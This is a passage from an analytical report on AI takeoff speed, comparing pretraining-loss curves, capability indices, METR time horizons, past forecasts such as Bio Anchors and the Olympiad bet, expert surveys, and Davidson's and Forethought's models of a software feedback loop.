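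Both measurements are correct. Loss depends only on how well a model predicts existing text, which it does without solving problems or writing out its reasoning first. Pachocki (2026) accepts in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that written reasoning doesn't lower this loss. Most of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which a measure of pretraining excludes by design.

Loss alone is a poor guide for estimating how much a missing ingredient would matter. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI hadn't found anything important, just as it released the most important new method in years.

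### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless thinks loss is the better guide to the long run. He argues that most techniques in modern AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on vast amounts of text, so progress in prediction drives progress in the rest of the field. To support a proposal for common safety limits, he published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The right-hand column converts each loss *L* into e^(−*L*), the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next piece of code.

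| Model | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, with a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between 4 and 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

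How large the 2026 improvement looks depends heavily on which earlier trend it is compared with. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 therefore came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a long flat stretch followed. The exception is GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025, which reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. If only new records count, as in AI Impacts' method, the first part of the 2026 improvement just brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached.

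At 0.022 a year, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. But loss isn't proportional to the effort behind it. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, so the same fall takes more compute the closer a model gets to that floor. For a rough idea of what the fall was worth, suppose the gap shrinks with compute at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the modern Transformer, with an exponent of 0.093. If the floor is *E*, the improvement equals a compute increase of

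[(0.91 − *E*) ÷ (0.76 − *E*)]^(1/0.093)

| Assumed floor | Equivalent increase in compute | Progress at 40× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7× | 6 months |
| 0.4 | 42× | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 1,200× | 23 months |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the loss floor for this sample of code, and the exponent comes from much smaller models trained on other text. The two losses are known to two decimal places, but the compute they represent could plausibly differ by a factor of more than 100.

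### Why the loss fell faster

The most consequential explanation is that AI has started to speed up AI research. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one AI brought to mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. Because that remark is about the future, we would need separate evidence to show that AI caused the break in OpenAI's curve in February 2026.

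gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller explanation and calls it the one to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model with the internal name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, long enough for another very large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated human ideas in one go, and then used computing power it already had.

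OpenAI could have made the whole improvement just by returning to the path it would have followed without the delay. At a more ordinary 12× a year, from compute growing 4× and methods improving 3×, three years of progress multiplies effective compute by about 1,700, more than any increase in the table. A floor much closer to 0.76 would imply a larger increase, so the calculation doesn't rule out help from AI, but the loss figures can be explained without it.

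A third possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict. For example, if a file went from 250 pieces to 240, a model's loss per piece would rise from 0.91 to 0.95 even if it predicted the whole file exactly as well as before. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden real progress and made the flat stretch look too flat. The tokenizer change can't explain the fall in 2026, since it happened two years earlier.

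The training text might matter more. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in that text. A company that includes more code will probably get a lower loss on code, whether or not its model predicts anything else better. He would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That would help because a model trained with 100 times as much compute and one trained with a better method can lie at the same point on a chart of loss over time.

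### Anthropic's curve and the missing break

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. It may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test text, so nobody can compare the levels directly. But the contrast favours gw's account, because if delayed work caused much of OpenAI's break, a company without the same delay should show a weaker one.

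Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the curve with several reservations. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which, when done at large scale at Anthropic, greatly raised scores on measures such as the Epoch index and left the loss almost unchanged. Lorica reports that Anthropic also sees two problems with a limit on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

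The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. This is the reverse of what happened with o3. METR expected a break, because a model that predicts text better is probably more capable in at least some ways.

Techkoll describes an explanation that Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more of it. Neither index limits how much a model writes, so either kind of progress can raise its score. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

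Suppose, using made-up numbers, that better use of long reasoning added 15 points a year to the index from 2024 to 2025, while better prediction added nothing. In 2026, prediction added 10 points and reasoning added 5. The index would rise by 15 points a year throughout, even though the contribution from each source changed sharply. This requires one kind of progress to slow down at about the time the other speeds up. That would be unlikely if they were independent, but a company with limited staff and chips may have to neglect one to work on the other.

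METR calls this a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less than its full reports. If it's right, a large advance in pretraining can fail to show up in an index, just as reasoning models didn't show up in loss. But that advance would not have made OpenAI's models improve any faster overall, so it matters less for takeoff unless both kinds of progress later speed up together.

### Why ability has no natural unit

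Ability has no unit like the joule, which lets physicists say that one explosion released twice as much energy as another. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ. An IQ of 130 is higher than 115, and 100 is higher than 85, but the two 15-point gaps don't necessarily represent the same difference in intelligence. They are equal in points because the scale's designers built it that way.

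In the formula behind the index, when *a* is 1, the odds of a right answer are e^(*θ* − *b*), which is the same as e^*θ* ÷ e^*b*. A researcher could instead call e^*θ* the model's ability and e^*b* the question's difficulty and would predict exactly the same scores, so no test result can show which scale is right. If the best model's *θ* rises from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 over three years, progress is steady on the *θ* scale, but on the e^*θ* scale ability goes from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4 to 20, and progress appears to accelerate.

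A sudden change of pace is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale than a large jump is. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a bend by the same factor, so a pace that doubled on a given date still doubled on the new scale. But it can change how large a jump looks relative to others, because it can stretch one part of the range and squeeze another.

No formula can convert loss into index scores, because GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different scores. Measuring either one more precisely wouldn't help. Even where the two agree, loss is hard to interpret. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

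Although time horizons are measured in a familiar unit, hours, Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying the horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian lets difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

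This could have made early progress look too fast. The best models had passed the easy stretch by March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour. Each doubling since then probably represents a larger gain in ability than earlier ones did, so the real speed-up may be larger than the shorter doubling time suggests.

The doubling time seems fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. If METR's estimates of human times are all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. That equals about four months of progress at the current rate, which is small compared with the disagreement between loss and the index.

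The Epoch index and the time horizon both sped up in 2024, but *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that they may share distortions, because people design benchmarks in response to what current models can do. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. WeirdML's straight line is consistent with shared distortions, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well.

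### One speed-up at each company

Nearly everyone can see a break in trend among Anthropic's models, but people disagree about which advance caused it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thinks AI help with research probably explains most of the difference.

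The writer nostalgebraist disputes the cause in a comment on METR's finding (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024). The best available models began improving about twice as fast on the Epoch index in mid-to-late 2024. When nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, the break proved to come from OpenAI, whose models sped up and overtook the others, while Anthropic's kept improving at their earlier pace. Anthropic's break came in late 2025. Like OpenAI's, it was a sudden doubling of pace, with a fairly steady trend before and after.

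OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, so the industry's pace did not quadruple. In 2024, people attributed OpenAI's acceleration to large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration, about a year later, shouldn't have the same explanation.

This is a strong argument because it explains two similar breaks with one cause. Which explanation is correct also matters a lot for takeoff, because a company can adopt large-scale reinforcement learning only once, while AI that helps with research can keep getting better at it.

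METR says it is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out one simple explanation. It doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, a change of method, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), 2 of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a factor that Anthropic redacted, saying only that it wasn't AI.

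dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models several times, and its appearance depended on which models went in. With the large Mythos models included, the data fit a sudden jump followed by a pace about 1.6 times the old one. With Mythos left out, the other models rise by almost 35 points a year, faster than Mythos's own 27 to 29. Both lines can't continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are partly catching up by learning from Mythos, and that the overall pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

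The timing of the acceleration is a problem for the version of METR's explanation in which Mythos caused it. Researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and the models they build with its help take months to train, so Anthropic's progress should have sped up only some time after Mythos became available inside the company. dprkay finds that a break this early makes sense only if an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, was already helping researchers enough to affect progress.

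OpenAI's loss curve gives METR's side some indirect support. It turned downward in February 2026, within a few months of Anthropic's break. Late-arriving reinforcement learning can't explain that turn, because reinforcement learning barely affects loss, but better coding agents could have helped both companies at about the same time. However, gw's two-year backlog also explains OpenAI's timing, without assuming that AI did any of the research.

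Future models could help show what caused Anthropic's break in trend. If it was a late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic's pace should stay near the new level. If it was AI help, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and rival companies with similar tools should speed up too. The Epoch index might not be the best measure for checking this. dprkay suggests that it may tend to produce straight lines, since people make harder benchmarks as soon as models master the old ones.

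## Forecasts and expert opinion checked against outcomes

If forecasters had a good record of predicting the size of AI advances, people could rely on their judgment about the next one. Researchers have tested small models to predict what large ones will be able to do. Others have published dates and probabilities, and surveys have collected the views of thousands of experts. Some of these predictions can now be compared with what happened.

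### From loss to abilities

Researchers can often forecast a large model's pretraining loss using a formula based on much smaller models, but forecasting what the large model will be able to do is harder. In 2022 Wei and colleagues claimed that some abilities are *emergent*, meaning that small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. If so, researchers can't predict these abilities by testing small models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers.

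Suppose each tenfold increase in compute raises the chance of getting any one digit of a ten-digit answer right by ten points, from 50% up to 90%. A score that gives credit for each digit rises steadily, but one that counts only perfect answers goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%, which looks like a sudden jump. A forecaster who tracked single digits could see the improvement coming, but anyone who needs the whole number would still see the model go quickly from useless to useful. The same effect occurs on long tasks, where one wrong step ruins the result.

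Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work on tasks where performance still jumps. Chance also affects the shape of the curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many models that learned addition with different random seeds, which set each model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many model sizes, scores on one kind of test fell into a high group and a low group. A researcher who trains one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

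### How often small models predict large ones

Lourie and colleagues checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study improved in a simple, predictable way as loss fell. They did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the details of the test. Two research groups used the same set of common-sense questions but offered different numbers of answer choices, and only one group's models improved steadily.

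The 39% is the share of tasks that followed a simple curve in one collection of models, so it doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts fail. More flexible methods can do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its earlier ones and from its loss on individual pieces of text. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. But a small average error can include a few large ones, possibly on the abilities that matter. For example, if 63 predictions were off by 1 point and three by 23 points, the average error would be 2 points.

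*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average scores all fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, even though the models differed in size and in how they stretched a limited supply of training text. This helps forecast how good the next model will be overall, but it helps less with takeoff, which may depend on one particular ability, such as completing a research project without human help.

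Some of the unreliability comes from poor experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. Small models were very sensitive to training settings. Testing 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size revealed no reliable trend, but testing 256 gave an accurate one. A badly tuned small model can distort the whole curve, which adds to the doubts about efficiency estimates based on small LSTMs.

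With good tuning, the researchers could also show from small models that one arrangement of the Transformer's layers works better as models grow. The field had once taken years to settle that question. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure a new method early, but the researchers already knew which two designs to compare, and small errors still built up when they extrapolated the loss itself.

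Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their designs differ. However, this finding doesn't show in advance which abilities a new, lower loss will bring. The match between loss and abilities can also fail when the data differ, and companies can raise a model's scores a lot after pretraining, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out.

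When OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. This is somewhat unfair to outside forecasters, who couldn't have made predictions on a scale that OpenAI hadn't yet published. But even with the scale, they probably couldn't have predicted abilities from loss alone, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss and very different abilities. Pachocki's forecast of further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 can be checked if people agree on which abilities would count.

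### One wrong number in Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then estimated when effective compute would reach that level, and her median date was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of Cotra's forecast held up well, including its reliance on compute. The big exception was how fast better methods make training more efficient. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, whereas later figures from Epoch AI put it at 200% a year, or a tripling.

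She had warned that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which found that the compute needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task no AI can do yet, and partly because the task might require progress on several problems at once. Growth of 30% a year means the compute needed halves about every 32 months.

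The table shows how much this assumption matters if effective compute has to grow 10¹²-fold, roughly the increase Astral Codex Ten mentions. The first three rows use the growth in training compute that Cotra's figures imply, about 2.8× a year, and the last row uses Epoch AI's 3.6×.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
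|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Image-recognition study, unadjusted | 1.7× | 4.7× | 18.0 |
| Epoch AI | 3× | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Epoch AI, with faster growth in training compute | 3× | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting only the efficiency estimate shortens the wait by eight and a half years. Correcting the growth in compute as well shortens it by less than another year and a half. Cotra's model is more complicated, so the table can't reproduce her dates. But it suggests that most of the efficiency error came from the study itself, because her adjustment accounts for only 3.6 of the eight and a half years. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching an old image model was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while methods for the most advanced models were improving faster.

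A published recalculation gives a larger shift, but it changed several inputs at once, so it doesn't isolate this assumption. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Whether Cotra's estimate of 30% a year was wrong also depends on what it should include, because Byrnes's narrower estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is about the same. People still disagree about the size of past advances, so forecasts of undiscovered ones are unlikely to be precise.

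Bio Anchors failed because it misjudged the rate of steady progress, not because it missed one enormous discovery. Over ten years, an efficiency gain of 1.3× a year compounds to 14×, while a gain of 3× a year compounds to about 59,000×. These totals differ by a factor of more than 4,000, which is larger than the jump from conventional explosives to nuclear weapons. A forecaster can therefore be wrong by the size of a huge breakthrough even when progress is steady.

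Yudkowsky had criticised the whole method, partly because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten thinks no such shift had happened by 2026, and treats reasoning models as a smaller change. On that reading, Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, but Cotra was right about how it would improve. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, made the more actionable criticism that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

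### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six difficult problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out his and Yudkowsky's estimates of the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

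In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental models had each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. One of OpenAI's researchers said its model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

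Yudkowsky did slightly better than Christiano. If we take their estimates as 16% and 8%, Yudkowsky thought the result twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have moved only slightly towards Christiano, giving him 52% of the weight, because both had thought gold unlikely.

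Before the outcome, Christiano said a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought it would be only weak evidence about their deeper disagreement. He said there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had worked on AI theorem proving because it had little economic value. His case for gradual progress applies to crowded fields with a lot of money at stake.

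The medal turned out to be somewhat more relevant than that, because OpenAI won it with a general reasoning model, not a specialised theorem prover, and companies were already investing heavily in reasoning models. So the result suggests that Christiano underestimated progress in a crowded field, though it doesn't show that the progress came in a jump.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the models may have shown hardly any new ability. On a difficulty scale used by the US team's coach, the five problems they solved were rated 25 or below. Google's AI had already solved a problem rated 30 in another contest, and an earlier specialised system had solved one rated 40. Neither model solved the remaining problem, which was rated 50. There are usually two hard problems, so the same models might have solved only four in a normal year, which is enough for gold in some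 years but not in others. Part of Yudkowsky's success may therefore be due to an unusually easy set of problems.

The forecasts also gave only the chance of reaching gold by a certain date, so a sudden jump in 2025 and steady improvement since 2021 would both have made Yudkowsky's estimate look better. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AI could take over within six to twelve months. That is a big change in how soon he thinks this could happen, but not necessarily in whether he expects a break in trend.

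### Forecasts over one year and five

Some forecasters have done well over a single year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts about AI progress in 2025. The median forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue growth. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model in 2024, so the forecasters were judging how far a known advance would go, which is easier than predicting a new one.

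The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's questions, a level the experts had expected to take about five years to reach. The questions change over time, so a later set could be harder.

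In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizons, this time at an 80% success rate. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every 7 months, which was METR's original estimate of the pace, so they were in effect forecasting that the recent speed-up would end. At the newer estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year.

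### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey to ask about an explosive speed-up. They surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues in October 2023, and published the full results in a journal in 2025. The survey defined human-level AI strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Not every respondent received every question.

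One question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents said how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct". Two other questions were about what would happen within 2 years and within 30 years of human-level AI.

| What the survey asked about | Median answer |
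|---|---|
| The argument for a more than tenfold speed-up is broadly correct | "Even chance" (41–60%) |
| Global technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 years |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 years |

The last row comes closest to describing a fast takeoff, and the typical researcher gave it a 10% chance within two years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

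The exact percentages deserve little weight, because wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116, even though the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability also expected human-level AI twice as soon as those asked for the probability for a given year.

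The answers about a speed-up hardly changed between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but the medians in the table stayed the same. Most were also the same as in 2016. Researchers may have thought recent progress was little guide to what happens after human-level AI, or may not have had detailed views on it.

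Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at leading companies. The sample isn't representative, since 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part, and ten participants came through personal connections or referrals. Company staff may expect faster growth because they see unpublished results, but people who already expect it may also be more likely to join those companies.

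Expert warnings have since become more prominent. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). In a new survey reported that November, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This shows widespread concern, but someone can want to slow down without thinking that a fast takeoff is likely, because even a 10% chance might be reason enough.

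### Why agreement among experts is weak evidence

When many people guess the weight of an animal, the average can be very accurate because they have all seen the animal and their mistakes partly cancel out. No AI researcher has seen the missing ingredient, if there is one, and researchers are likely to make the same mistakes because they have read many of the same papers and watched the same models improve.

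Statisticians can estimate how much this matters. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

people whose errors are independent. With 2,778 people and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. A larger survey gives a more precise measure of what researchers believe, but it can't remove an error that they share. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about their narrower confidence interval in 2023, which came from having more respondents, not from closer agreement among them.

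Experts also get little practice at predicting AI takeoff because nobody has observed one, whereas weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows that experts can badly misjudge how AI will do even on a test that already exists.

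Experts' opinions are more useful where they have evidence of their own. People inside AI companies know how much of the research AI already does, so their warnings about a software feedback loop deserve more weight than a guess about an unknown method. GovAI, an AI policy research group, reports in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. GovAI still calls the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary. Researchers could also learn a lot about a new method if several of them tested it separately and found similar gains, but only after someone had discovered it.

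## Models that turn an unknown gap into a takeoff speed

Whoever builds a formal model of takeoff speed has to put a number on every assumption, so other people can change a number and see how much the predicted speed changes. They still can't learn the size of an undiscovered advance from the model.

### Distance divided by speed

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson treats progress towards AGI as a distance to cover at some speed. The distance is the factor by which effective training compute must increase to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. His best guess is 10,000×, or 4 orders of magnitude, but he thinks anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude is plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run.

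Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* calculates the percentages by weighting each task according to how much people earned from it in 2020. It counts AI as able to do a task only if companies could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year.

Davidson uses "takeoff" to mean crossing this gap, which ends at human-level AI, where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson expects the next stage, from AGI to superintelligence, to take less than a year. The same calculation works for either stage. Greenblatt's estimates of the gap from skilled to strongly superhuman range from 30× to 38,000×, or about 1.5 to 4.6 orders of magnitude.

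Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. Gaps of 1, 4 and 8 orders of magnitude then take 1, 4 and 8 years to cross. An unforeseen advance worth 3 orders of magnitude at the start would close the smallest gap immediately and cut the 4 years to 1 and the 8 years to 5. If effective compute instead grows 40× a year, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude, the same gaps take 7.5 months, 2.5 years and 5 years without such an advance.

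Davidson's evidence supports different estimates of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would make the gap about 5 orders of magnitude. The link between brain size and IQ in humans suggests only 1 or 2, if it holds for brains ten times larger than ours. The gap could also be more than 5 if some work requires training on tasks that last a month instead of ten seconds, because a month is about 260,000 times as long. His best guess of 4 is a compromise between these estimates, and he says the evidence only weakly informs it.

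He then estimates the speed in stages. Human investment alone would cover about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes 8 years. Simulating more of the practical constraints raises that to 12 years. Letting AI do a growing share of research and other work in the economy cuts it to 5. Finally, he runs 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The median crossing takes 2.9 years, with a tenth taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5.

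Partial automation helps this much because people move to whatever AI can't yet do. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can put twice as much work into the other half, so output at least doubles. If AI for the automated half is also unlimited, Davidson's best guess is that output rises 8×. For a share *x* of tasks, his estimates range from 1/(1 − *x*) to 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating 75% of research would therefore multiply research output by 4 to 64.

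Davidson also adopted the slow software progress assumed in Bio Anchors, and expected software efficiency to double about every 2.2 years during the crossing. If it instead triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates, the average speed in the 8-year calculation rises from 0.5 to about 0.84 orders of magnitude a year, and the crossing takes less than five years.

If the compute needed for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because AI able to do 20% of the work arrives earlier and has longer to help with research.

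Davidson assumes that AGI comes from scaling and improving current methods, without a new paradigm, and that AI improves smoothly as researchers put in more work. So his simulations don't model the missing ingredient that worries Yudkowsky and Byrnes. After running them, he uses his judgment to account for the chance of a jump.

### A loop that speeds up or dies out

The software feedback loop needs a different calculation because its speed changes as it runs. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same chips can run two such researchers.

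If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need 3 months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it takes 1.5 months. If this pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after 8 months.

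What matters is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. One doubling of software then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software also doubles the research done per month. Each doubling therefore takes

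2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The loop speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The table shows how long it takes software to double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. The last column assumes the first doubling takes one month, a starting pace Eth and Davidson also use.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, in multiples of the first | If the first takes a month |
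|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00× | 1,023 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19× | 24.6 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1.00× | 10 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89× | 6.3 | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71× | 3.3 | 3 months |

A loop that is slowing down can still be fast. With *r* at 0.8, software improves about 1,000-fold in two years. The same gain takes roughly as long when effective compute grows 40× a year. The loop, however, would achieve it without any new chips, and with AI that could already do all of its own research.

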